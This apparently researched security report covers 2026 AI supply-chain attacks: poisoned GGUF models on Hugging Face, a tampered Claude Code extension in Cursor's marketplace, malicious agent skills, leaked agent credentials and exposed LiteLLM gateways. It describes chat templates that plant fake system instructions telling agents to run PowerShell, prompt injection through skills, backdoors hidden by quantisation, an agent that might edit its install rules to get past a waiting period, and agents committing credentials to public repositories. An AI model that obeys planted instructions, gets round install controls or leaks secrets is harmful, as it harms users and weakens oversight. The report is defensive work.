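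Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the machine that had uploaded it. It collected the passwords and keys it found there and posted them to Hugging Face, as it would have done with a victim's. This exposed the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's task list, which showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning. The methods were old, but the agent took only an afternoon to replace a model that scanners could recognise with one that passed their checks.

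Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Nine were tests, two were for stolen data, and only two were finished attacks. JFrog found no data from any victim.

The malware sent what it stole to Hugging Face, so a company that lets its model servers reach the hub would probably have let the traffic through. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing these servers to download from the hub while blocking uploads. That should cause little disruption, since a server that only runs models rarely has to publish any.

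### Five GGUF models and a delayed trigger

Düzgün, who publishes security research as malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or similar, meaning someone had removed the model's refusals. Unfamiliar accounts often publish such versions, so users have little reason to be surprised by one.

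The first account, Mir2k, uploaded two GGUF models with a Windows trojan appended after the weights. Programs that run GGUF files read only the parts listed in the file's header, so the models worked normally. Each model's chat template made it start every answer with a command that would extract and launch the trojan. Users were safe unless they ran the command. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

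The second account, timdedid, published the same file under three names, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command line. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to carry it out. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

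Reports differ on when Mir2k uploaded its models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) and Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) give 22 and 24 November, while ThreatRoundup mentions only 22 November. The accounts are consistent if Mir2k created its 14 repositories on the 22nd, as ThreatRoundup reports, and uploaded the second model two days later. The other 12 repositories were empty placeholders named after models people were expecting.

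The more important date for users is 26 November, when Mir2k replaced both clean templates with malicious ones. 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the files were completely clean before then, but KIberblick and ThreatRoundup both report that the files contained the trojan from the start and lacked only the trigger. Anyone who downloaded a model on 25 November therefore has the trojan on disk.

Pinning a version would have kept the harmless template. The waiting period has to restart with every change, because Mir2k's repositories were four days old when their templates changed, and a rule that only blocked repositories less than three days old would have failed.

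Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five models. File size may partly explain this, since KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of the timdedid file, which KIberblick confirmed by its hash, was still available on Ollama that day, with 173 downloads.

### How common malicious models are

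Düzgün's five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and 黃 reports 2,807 by the time they were removed. Düzgün calls the downloaders victims in the post's headline but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Many of the downloads also predate the trigger or never led to anyone running a command.

The five models are a tiny share of the hub, although the share depends on what they are compared with.

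| What was counted | Number found | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious models among all public model repositories | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1 in 655,000 |
| The same models among GGUF repositories | 5 | 226,310 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Models with unsafe or suspicious issues, according to Protect AI | 51,700 | about 1.4 million | 1 in 27 |

The GGUF rate is the more useful of the first two because both campaigns used that format. Düzgün searched chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files. That search would have missed a script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter, or a template whose instructions looked innocent.

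The scan also covered only one day, and malicious repositories don't last long. Hugging Face had removed the ARTEX agent's models two days earlier. Three days after the scan, attackers began creating thousands of pages to lure people looking for game cheats, including 3,501 Spaces (hosted apps) and 201 model repositories, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Many of those repositories were empty and the malware was on an outside website, so a scan while the pages were up might still have found nothing in the files.

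Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub for Hugging Face, has a much higher count of 51,700 models because it includes anything unsafe or suspicious. That is probably closer to 4 per cent of the repositories scanned than to 1 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues report four million scans covering 1.4 million repositories, whereas The Next Web (2026) gives more than four million as the number of models examined. Most of the flagged models may be harmless. The flagged model that GitHub projects mention most often is a tiny test model made by Hugging Face.

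Neither count gives the chance that a particular download is malicious, because people don't choose models at random. The fake Privacy Filter was a single repository, but it topped the trending list. Even if 99 per cent of its downloads were fake, the remaining 2,440 would match the total downloads for all five of Düzgün's models.

### Backdoors trained into the weights

The attacks described so far all run a program on the user's machine. A backdoor trained into the weights, such as one that makes a model write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase, does harm only through the model's output. There is no evidence that any of the campaigns described above used one.

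Researchers have recently shown that quantisation can hide such a backdoor. Many slightly different weights round to the same stored value, so an attacker can train a model that misbehaves when quantised, then adjust its full-precision weights until the unquantised model behaves well, without changing the values they round to. Earlier attacks worked only on simple rounding methods, but the newer work succeeded on three popular language models with the more complex methods used for GGUF files. Someone could therefore test the full-precision model, find nothing wrong, convert it to GGUF on their own machine and end up with the backdoored version.

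A chat template can imitate a trained backdoor. Düzgün cites experiments by Fogel and colleagues, who tested poisoned templates on 18 models, including some that activated only when a trigger phrase appeared. A template is a short text that a person can read and replace, whereas nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way.

Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, removes hidden data and rebuilds the file with the weights unchanged, so a backdoor trained into the model would remain. The backdoor category in Protect AI's scanner covers hidden changes to a model's structure, not behaviour learned in training.

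Re-downloading doesn't help either if the publisher trained the backdoor, because every copy has it and a matching hash only confirms that the copy is exact. A fresh download helps when someone altered a file after publication and a clean original still exists. Otherwise, users have to rely on knowing who trained the model and on limiting what its output can do, for example by reviewing the code it writes. No scan has measured how common trained backdoors are, so the lack of known cases on the hub is weak evidence that they are rare.

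### How flaws spread through derived models

Developers often fine-tune a published model, training it further for their own purpose, and publish the result as a new model. Nguyen and colleagues followed 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged. Of these, 136 had served as the base for 419 derived models, which had 22,963 downloads in total. Protect AI had also flagged 43 of the 419. More of them might warrant a flag, because in the example the study examined most closely, most of the derived models had never been scanned.

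Protect AI flagged distilbert-student, a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, because loading its pickle file could run code. Only four of its 24 derived models have moved to safetensors.

Fine-tuning normally writes a new weights file, so malicious code in the original pickle probably wouldn't carry over into the derived model. The code would still run on the computer of whoever did the fine-tuning, and could steal that person's publishing credentials. A backdoor trained into the original weights is more likely to carry over, because fine-tuning starts from those weights.

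Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 flagged models mentioned in 5,040 GitHub repositories, and some had reached container images that companies might deploy. The search matched exact model names, so a mention doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model. The study also looked for recurring patterns in Python code from 817 of these repositories, and none of the patterns included a check of a model's origin. Some repositories may still check, because the method kept only the 50 most common patterns for each software library.

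A warning on the hub stays on the original model's page, so a company that uses a derived model may never see it. To find out whether it is affected, the company has to know which model each of its own models came from. Hugging Face records this in a "base model" tag, but only if the uploader fills it in.

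## Extensions, skills and coding agents as installers of software

The malicious models on Hugging Face mostly came from unfamiliar accounts, so a cautious user could have avoided them. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under its real name, which developers could receive as a routine update.

### The altered Claude Code extension

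Cursor uses the open-source code of VS Code, Microsoft's editor. Microsoft's terms limit its extension store to its own products, so Cursor and similar editors rely on Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's store, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Cursor's marketplace serves extensions to developers from its own cache, and the attacker replaced files in that cache.

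From 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, the cache served altered copies of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. They had Anthropic's real extension identifier, so checking the publisher's name would not have revealed the tampering. Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware pointed out in Infobae's *Hasta 5.000 usuarios de Cursor instalaron una versión falsa de Claude Code* (2026) that anyone with automatic updates enabled could have received the malware without doing anything.

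The malware ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine, then tried to open a tunnel through which the attacker could connect. It also sent out the computer's name, its public IP address, the developer's Git email and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. Calum Hall of Phorion, the security company that analysed the extension, told Help Net Security that the variable names would let the attacker see which machines to go after first.

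Most of the break-ins probably failed. Turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Windows and macOS machines, and the malware also contained errors. But on a Mac that already allowed remote login, the backdoor was ready to use. Cursor's figure of 5,000 is the maximum number of users who requested the affected versions, so it is a poor estimate of how many machines the attacker could enter.

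### How a supplier's key led to the marketplace

The Cursor attack began at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other companies. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks for a shared storage area. Cursor warned its users within a day but did not explain the break-in until its report, which Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) dates to 13 November.

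The stolen Fireworks AI key gave the attacker read-only access to storage that held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some records contained working credentials in plain text. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used these to get into several online services that Cursor uses internally, where they found non-production source code, support data and credentials that customers had sent to support staff. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor as saying that a credential stolen from this internal data let the attacker write to the marketplace cache.

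A team that ranked its keys by their permissions would have put this one near the bottom because it was read-only. But its blast radius depended on what was in the files, which still contained credentials.

Fireworks may have lost the key through another supplier. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that a cloud provider hosting Fireworks' research machines had a security problem on 23 October and that attackers used it to enter Fireworks' development systems the next day. But TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* describes more than one breach at Fireworks that month, including one that exposed API keys and tokens, so it is unclear which breach exposed Cursor's key. Other Fireworks customers lost data too. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers, and Notion said the breach affected fewer than 1 per cent of its workspaces.

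TecnoAndroid also reports that Cursor noticed unusual activity, revoked the Fireworks key and rotated the credentials it knew were exposed, but that the attackers already had the marketplace credential. If that order is right, Cursor repeated the mistake Aqua Security made in March by cutting off the attackers' original access while a credential they had stolen still worked.

Cursor may also have reopened the marketplace too soon. By 30 October it had rebuilt the marketplace and put it back online, saying that there was no further risk, but it later reported that it had detected and blocked the attacker's last activity on 1 November. Cursor found no other altered extensions.

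### Who could remove it

Only Cursor could withdraw the malicious files, which were in its cache. Anthropic had not published them, and its release process was intact. On 30 October Anthropic released version 2.1.314 on Open VSX and in Microsoft's store, but had no control over Cursor's cache. Microsoft could only confirm that its store and the npm version of Claude Code were clean.

For about a day, it was unclear whom to contact. Phorion's first report named Open VSX as the source, which Phorion corrected on 31 October, according to menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor*. Anyone who relied on the first version would have asked the Eclipse Foundation to remove a file it did not have, and users of Windsurf, another editor that uses Open VSX, would have searched their machines unnecessarily.

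Cursor removed the files, shut the whole marketplace while it checked the other extensions, and worked with the cloud provider hosting the attacker's server to take it offline. That stopped the tunnels, but the SSH key and startup scripts stayed on affected machines even after users uninstalled the extension. Cursor published scripts to find and remove them. It also advised users to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and replace every credential from a different, trusted computer.

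Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that the best defence against a malicious update from a real publisher is to watch the software's behaviour, since a coding extension has no reason to plant SSH keys. This is convincing, and the same approach would have worked against the startup files in the LiteLLM attacks. Comparing files could also have helped, since StepSecurity found that the altered extension was about 7 KB larger than the previous clean version. An editor that checked each extension against its author's signature, instead of trusting the store, would have rejected the altered version.

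### Extensions that do what they promise

Attackers can reach developers by publishing malicious plugins in a marketplace, without breaking into it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fifteen JetBrains Marketplace Plugins Found Stealing API Keys* reports that Aikido Security found at least 15 such plugins for JetBrains' code editors, all posing as AI assistants. The plugins worked as advertised, but when a user pasted in an API key for OpenAI, DeepSeek or another provider, the plugin both used the key and sent it to the attacker. The plugins had about 70,000 installs, though not everyone who installed one will have entered a key.

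An extension may be able to read API keys without asking for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) reports LayerX's finding that Cursor kept API keys and session tokens in a local database that any installed extension, even a colour theme, could read. Cursor replied that users were responsible for setting boundaries on this access. The problem remained on 28 April, six months before the attack on the marketplace.

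Editors also recommend extensions. The security company Koi found that Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity had inherited a list of recommendations from VS Code, including some extensions that did not exist on Open VSX. Anyone could have registered the missing names, but Koi did so first, with empty placeholders. More than 500 people installed the one for PostgreSQL, a database, even though its description said it was a placeholder, according to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*.

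### Text that an agent obeys

Unlike an ordinary package, a skill or an MCP server can do harm through its text alone.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. The instructions can be in a web page, a bug report, a tool description or a skill. The attack works because a model receives the user's request, the descriptions of its tools and the contents of any file it opens as one sequence of text. The model has learned to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing enforces the distinction.

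Skills are especially hard to scan because users install them for the agent to follow, so a scanner can't simply flag text that gives orders. An instruction to copy a project's settings to an outside server might be a backup feature or theft, depending on what the user wanted.

The text has no permissions of its own, so it relies on the agent's. If the agent can read the developer's SSH keys and send data over the network, one sentence may be enough to make it steal the keys. Because the genuine agent carries out the theft, an antivirus tool has no malicious file to find. Limiting what the agent can read and where it can send data helps protect the keys even if nobody recognises the sentence as hostile.

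Pinning protects text as well as code if both are in the downloaded package. It doesn't protect users of a remote MCP server, because the server's operator can change the tool descriptions at any time and the developer's lock file doesn't record them.

Compromised MCP servers are found mainly in research and conference demonstrations, while most real incidents hit package repositories and ordinary developer workflows, as Jaushin Lee, chief executive of Zentera Systems, says in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*. But 2026 has produced exceptions, including the MCP server that February's npm worm installed and the malicious release of dforge-mcp in September. Attackers have also published malicious skills.

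### How many public skills are malicious

The largest count comes from *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which examined 98,380 skills from public community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious by checking their behaviour. That is about 1 in 630, compared with the 1 in 45,000 that Düzgün found among GGUF models on Hugging Face. The two searches looked for different things, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Skills could plausibly be malicious more often, though, because an attacker can write one in a few paragraphs of text and doesn't need to supply a working model.

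A single actor was responsible for 85 of the malicious skills (54.1 per cent). Without that actor, the rate of malicious skills falls to about 1 in 1,400. One person using a template, or one successful takedown, can therefore change a registry's apparent danger by a factor of two.

The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, because requiring confirmed behaviour keeps false alarms low but misses skills that act maliciously only in circumstances the test did not reproduce. The count also covers only public registries and weights every skill equally, so it doesn't measure how likely a developer is to install a malicious one.

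### Credentials that agents leave behind

The Cursor attack depended on old agent sessions that contained credentials. Three other cases from November, collected in 一色's *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ*, suggest that this problem is common.

Claude Code asks before it runs a command. If the user chooses not to be asked again, it stores the approved command in a settings file, along with any password the command contains. The security company Apiiro found 1,379 credentials in such files across 1,122 public GitHub repositories. Two widely used secret scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed the credentials in 215 files, about a fifth of the total. GitGuardian later ran a broader search and found 31,088 credentials, of which 5,343 still worked.

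Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that the file is meant to stay on the user's machine and that the leaks came from people who created and committed it by hand. Claude Code does tell Git to ignore the file, but only on the computer where Claude Code created it. Apiiro replied with evidence suggesting that the agent also contributed. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. A co-author label doesn't prove that the agent chose to include the file, but it makes a purely human mistake less likely in those cases.

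Together AI, which runs models for other companies, reported on 21 November that a coding agent had committed a credential to a public repository. The credential gave access to a private Hugging Face repository containing samples of customers' prompts. An automated scan caught the mistake and the company reversed the commit, but someone had already copied the credential and downloaded the prompts. The thief then searched the prompts for more credentials and tried at least five. Those five were decoys that a security company had planted to detect such use, so the thief may have tried others that nobody was monitoring.

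The internet-monitoring company Infrawatch reported an attack on coding agents that their owners had left reachable from the internet. The attacker changed the agents' settings to send their requests to a fake model service, which could then read everything the agents read and steer what they did. The attacker collected 77 credentials this way.

### Packages that nobody chose

An agent that needs a missing function may pick a package, install it and run it before a person has even seen its name.

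Bloom Security, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks, measured how often agents install packages. According to Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, not counting dependencies. Adebayo also gives a rate of two to three direct installations a day for developer machines, or only 60 to 90 a month. The figures agree if the daily rate is for each agent, since developers often run five or more. Every unpinned installation is another chance to fetch a release during its exposure window.

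Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Attackers can ask popular models for help with common tasks, note the invented names, and register those that come up repeatedly. The next person or agent to follow the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. Lee names PhantomRaven as an active campaign of this kind. The attack works even when someone copies the suggested name exactly, whereas typosquatting relies on people mistyping the name of a real package.

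A lock file doesn't help the first time a project adds an invented package, because it would record the attacker's file. Waiting periods help only while the package is new, and an attacker can register a name weeks in advance. A better check is whether the package has a linked repository with real activity and other projects that depend on it. An internal store that offers only approved packages is stricter still, because unapproved packages fail to install.

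### What an agent could have checked on npm

The package can also be the right one but have a new owner. Until October 2026, npm's trusted publishing identified a project's GitHub repository by name rather than by permanent ID. If a maintainer renamed or deleted their GitHub account, someone else might have registered the old name, recreated the repository and workflow, and, without stealing anything, obtained a genuine identity token that npm would accept.

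Bloom found more than 1,500 packages open to this attack. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. The packages had more than 10 million downloads in total, or fewer than 7,000 each on average, so most were probably obscure. Bloom also says that it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them. This shows that agents do try to install such packages, though an exposed package has not necessarily been hijacked.

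An agent could have made several checks before installing a release from a hijacked package:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The version and hash match the lock file | Keeps the old release, so the hijacked one never installs |
| The attestation is valid and names the expected repository | Passes, because the attacker has the same name |
| The repository's permanent ID matches the one in an earlier attestation | Fails and exposes the change, if an earlier release had an attestation |
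| The release is at least a few days old | Helps only if someone else notices the hijacking in time |

Attestations from GitHub's pipelines record the repository's ID as well as its name, so the third check was possible before the fix. Few people would compare two long ID numbers before installing a package, but a program can do it every time. The registry is a better place for the check, since one change there protects everyone who installs from it.

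### Agents compared with the people they replace

The strongest arguments against coding agents are that they install more packages and can leak secrets. They keep records that few people think to clean, and at Together AI an agent published a credential it should not have touched. Sharma also argues that agents and automatic updates increasingly do the installing, which gives people fewer chances to notice something odd.

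But people were not checking much either, judging by the many unpinned LiteLLM installations in March and the installs of Koi's labelled placeholder. An agent can look up a package's age, read its install script, compare its attestations and write a lock file with hashes on every installation, which in principle makes it a better installer than a developer in a hurry.

Evidence that agents do this unprompted is missing. In Bloom's example, the agent was about to go ahead with the installation when a security product stopped it. An agent that checks packages by reading their documentation also exposes itself to prompt injection, because the author of a malicious package also writes its documentation.

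Installation rules are safest when ordinary software enforces them, whether a person or a coding agent requests the package. pip and npm apply the same settings to both, so pinned versions, blocked install scripts and waiting periods also cover agents. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends pinning and a short review window for developer tools too, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. Extensions need the same controls because an editor that updates them automatically bypasses pip and npm settings.

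These settings are usually in files that the agent can edit. If an installation fails because a release is too new, the agent may look for a way around the rule, and changing one line could be enough. A company can prevent this by applying the waiting period in its internal package store, where the agent can't change it, and blocking direct access to the public registries.

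## Exposed AI gateways and the theft of model access

An internal package store gives a company one place to control what its developers install. An AI gateway does much the same for the models they use, but it also stores the keys to the company's paid model accounts. In 2026, two malicious releases of LiteLLM gave attackers one way to get those keys. Other attackers broke into gateways that companies had left open to the internet, without tampering with any package.

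### What a gateway stores

The provider keys are the obvious target. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, writes that a single record in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key for a whole organisation, an Anthropic key with administrator rights over a workspace, and credentials for Amazon's model service. A thief who copies these keys can use them directly with the provider, without the gateway.

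The gateway also has its own keys. The master key gives administrative control of the gateway. Virtual keys, which the gateway issues to its users, work only through the gateway and can have their own budgets.

Every prompt and response also passes through the gateway, and many companies log them. Prompts can contain source code or customer records, and a company can't revoke a copied prompt as it can a stolen key. The logs may also be stored in another service with its own keys. In March 2025 researchers disclosed a LiteLLM flaw that leaked keys for Langfuse, a logging service, and Wiz's *CVE-2025-0330* notes that these keys could give access to all stored requests.

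Logs from coding agents are worse. An agent's traffic includes whatever it reads, so its logs can hold working credentials, as Cursor's did.

The gateway's server usually has a cloud identity as well, and gets temporary credentials for it from the metadata service, an internal address that outsiders can't reach. But LiteLLM lets administrators create routes that forward requests to any address, including that one. Wiz reported this to LiteLLM, which treats it as intended behaviour, so an attacker with administrator rights can still use such a route to get the credentials and enter the cloud account.

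Microsoft (2026) described a break-in that used several of these. The attacker probably exploited an exposed LiteLLM gateway through a command-execution flaw and a second flaw that removed the need to log in. The malware copied keys from the gateway's environment variables, then used a database password found there to copy the provider settings and virtual keys. It also mined cryptocurrency, deleted rival miners and added an SSH key so the attacker could return.

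Microsoft found that an attacker had used a different method on RAGFlow, a program that lets models answer questions from a company's documents. The attacker altered the application to send out each provider key as a user entered it. A company that rotated its keys by entering new ones in the compromised application would have exposed those too.

### Wiz's scan of public gateways

In February 2026 Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly accessible LiteLLM gateways. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported in September that 9.6 per cent either required no authentication or accepted a default master key. *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (Expert Insights, 2026) gives the count as 294 gateways, of which 191 required no key and 103 accepted the default, which LiteLLM's quickstart guides print.

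Some of the 294 open gateways may have been decoys, because Wiz and several other security companies run fake ones to attract attackers. Owners may also have closed some since the scan. The scan covered only public gateways, though, and Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it sees.

Wiz then used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source for flaws. It found an authentication bypass in the part of the gateway that connects to MCP servers, and a flaw that let a logged-in administrator run code on the server. The bypass reaches only the MCP servers, so it doesn't provide the administrator access that the second flaw requires, although the subtitle of *Off Guard*, "from authentication bypass to cloud compromise", suggests that one led to the other. The default key did provide that access, so on versions before 1.82.0, anyone who knew the key could take control of the gateway's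 container.

The bypass was still serious because it exposed any MCP servers the company had made available to all users. LiteLLM's documentation recommends that setting for "low-risk" tools such as internal knowledge bases, but a stranger could learn a lot from tools that pose little risk among colleagues.

Attackers were looking for gateways with weak or missing keys well before Wiz published. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 requests to its decoys between 7 April and 1 June. All but 17 tried to make the gateway send its own master key to the attacker's server. The attack worked only if the gateway had no master key or still used the default.

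### Exploitation and official warnings

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers have exploited and sets federal agencies a deadline for dealing with each one. It added at least three LiteLLM flaws in 2026:

- On 8 May, a database injection flaw that needed no login, with a deadline of 11 May, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, a record in the US National Vulnerability Database.
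- On 8 June, the command-execution flaw that Microsoft believes was used in the break-in it investigated, with a deadline of 22 June, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*.
- On 2 September, the authentication bypass that Wiz had found. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the date.

These listings confirm exploitation but come too late to serve as early warnings. Clark saw the first attempt on the database flaw on 26 April, 36 hours after the advisory reached GitHub's global database and 12 days before CISA's listing. Wiz's decoys recorded use of the authentication bypass on 7 July, the day before NVD's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) appeared and eight weeks before CISA listed it. LiteLLM had released a fix for the bypass in April, so companies that waited for an official record were exposed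 to a flaw that routine upgrades would already have fixed.

A waiting period for new releases need not conflict with fast patching. LiteLLM released the fix for the database flaw before publishing its own advisory on 20 April. When the global alert went out on 24 April, the fixed version was already more than three days old, so a three-day waiting period would not have blocked it.

The attacker whom Clark observed went directly to the tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and environment settings. Clark saw no sign that the attacker then used any stolen key, but still advises replacing every key on any gateway that was public while vulnerable. LiteLLM recommended upgrading and reviewing the database's query history. Clark's advice is safer because many databases don't keep a full history, so finding no suspicious queries doesn't rule out theft.

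### How thieves test and resell access

LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models, was first documented in May 2024, according to *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026). Early attackers stole cloud credentials and checked which models the account could use. Later attackers tried to enable models that the victim had never turned on, so a company can receive a large AI bill for a cloud account in which it runs no AI.

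The trade in stolen model access now has separate stages. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. Automated scanners first looked for open model servers. Two to eight hours later, machines linked to the marketplace silver.inc tested which models each server offered and how good the answers were. The marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price.

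A thief who has a gateway's default key can test it by asking the model one question. In Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, attackers asked the model its name, and the answer shows which provider is behind the gateway. Wiz thinks this helps them decide whether to steal the provider key or just use the gateway. Sellers also offer "checkers", programs that test whether stolen keys and login sessions still work.

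The resellers Unit 42 describes often advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces as "transfer stations". A transfer station is a kind of AI gateway that forwards each customer's request using a working key from its pool and bills the customer in its own credits. If a victim revokes one key, the station can switch to another, and its customers may not notice. The operator can also read customers' prompts or send them to a cheaper model than the one the customers paid for.

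In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) found resellers that register fake accounts to collect free credits, so cheap access doesn't prove that someone stole a key. One of these resellers, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users and relied on $100 credits from Amazon. Neither Kirk nor Unit 42 estimates how much of the market depends on theft.

### What a stolen key can cost

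Kirk reports that a software architect was billed $25,000 in April for use he had not authorised, and that an organisation was billed nearly $1 million. Unit 42 also describes a loss of nearly $1 million, in which the thieves connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes. The two losses of nearly $1 million may be the same case.

Unit 42 puts the traffic of a transfer station at tens of millions of requests a day, and the fees at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose thieves run up $200,000 a day on one company's account, from 8 p.m. on Friday until someone notices at 8 a.m. on Monday:

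- Hourly cost: $200,000 ÷ 24 = about $8,333.
- Cost over the weekend: 60 hours × $8,333 = about $500,000.
- Seller's income at Kirk's discounts of 70 to 90 per cent: $50,000 to $150,000.

The victim would pay between $3.33 and $10 for each dollar the seller earned, and a seller who pays nothing for the models can profit at almost any price. This is a pessimistic estimate, because a station normally spreads its traffic over many keys and Kirk's discounts are from subscription prices. At the same rate, the architect's $25,000 would have taken three hours to accumulate.

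With a hard limit of $1,000 per day, the same weekend would cost at most $4,000, because it spans four calendar days. Many providers set no limit by default, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and bill only at the end of a cycle. Unit 42 says that victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

### Provider keys, cloud identities and publishing credentials

| | AI provider key | Cloud identity | Publishing credential |
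|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Usually until someone revokes it | Often hours for temporary credentials; until revocation for stored access keys | 15 minutes for PyPI's trusted publishing; often until revocation for a stored token |
| Scope | Models in a workspace or organisation, sometimes with administrator rights | Whatever its roles allow, such as storage, secrets and models | New versions of one or more packages |
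| Spending limit | Often none unless the customer sets one | Mostly alerts, which don't stop spending | Not relevant, because the people who install the package bear the harm |
| Logging | The provider's usage and billing records | The cloud account's audit log | The registry's public release history |
| Who can revoke it | The customer's administrators, or the provider | The cloud account's administrators, who can also cut the role's permissions | The maintainers, or the registry |

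Theft of a provider key is probably the hardest of the three to notice. The thief's requests to a model look much like the customer's own, and the company's gateway has no record of any sent straight to the provider. A malicious release is public, so security companies can spot it within minutes. A spending limit can cap much of the damage from a stolen key, though, but not from the other two.

The categories overlap. Amazon sells access to models through ordinary cloud accounts on its Bedrock service, so a cloud credential can also be a model key, as it was for the thief who tested stolen Amazon keys in October. A cloud identity that can read a company's secret store may give an attacker both other types, so its blast radius is generally the largest.

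### Controls and their gaps

Microsoft advises companies to issue each team a virtual key with a spending limit instead of sharing the master key. If a virtual key leaks from a laptop, the thief can spend only that key's budget, and the company can revoke it without disrupting other teams. But LiteLLM doesn't tie keys to network addresses by default, so a stolen key works from anywhere that can reach the gateway.

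Virtual keys also depend on the gateway's permission checks, which failed repeatedly in 2026. The security company Check Point found that any user, even one with read-only access, could take over a LiteLLM gateway, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.83.9. In June another company, Obsidian, published an attack that began with a user's right to create their own keys, according to Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway*.

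A budget in the gateway doesn't limit a thief who uses the provider key directly, so the company needs a second limit at the provider. Unit 42 warns that thieves who steal a privileged account rather than just a key can remove billing limits and turn off alerts. A limit can also cause an outage, because the company's own product stops working once the thief has spent the budget. Separate keys for production and testing would at least keep a leak in one from stopping the other.

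Kirk recommends accepting a key only from listed network addresses. This is one of the best defences against resale, since a transfer station's requests come from unlisted addresses. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls the gateway, because that attacker's requests come from a listed address.

Short-lived credentials reduce the value of old leaks, such as the agent-platform key that LiteLLM forgot to revoke. They help less against thieves who use a stolen credential within minutes, or against malware that can request a new one from the same machine.

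Microsoft advises moving keys from environment variables to a secret store, which would have prevented the first step of the break-in it investigated. However, the gateway still has to load each key to use it, and Wiz saw attackers read a master key from the running program's memory.

Scanners cannot reach a gateway on an internal network, and Clark thinks exposing one directly to the internet is no longer defensible. Attackers can still get to an internal gateway through employees' accounts or malicious updates. Zenity Labs suggests also blocking the gateway from contacting the metadata service and any unapproved address. This would have stopped the theft attempts Zenity recorded, but it would not stop a thief who sends requests through the gateway to an approved provider.

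The logs are the hardest part to fix. A company can remove recognisable keys before it stores a prompt, but pattern matching misses some, as it did in the leaked Claude Code settings files. Recording only the sender, model and cost of each request would keep most secrets out of the logs and still reveal unusual spending. But after a theft, the company would have no record of what its agents had sent, so it would have to replace every credential they could have read.

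## What the cases share, where they differ, and the argument for one threat model

To replace every credential its agents could have read, a company needs the people who run the gateway, the people who release the software and the people who manage the cloud account. Whether they should share one threat model and one playbook depends on how often a single attack involves all of them.

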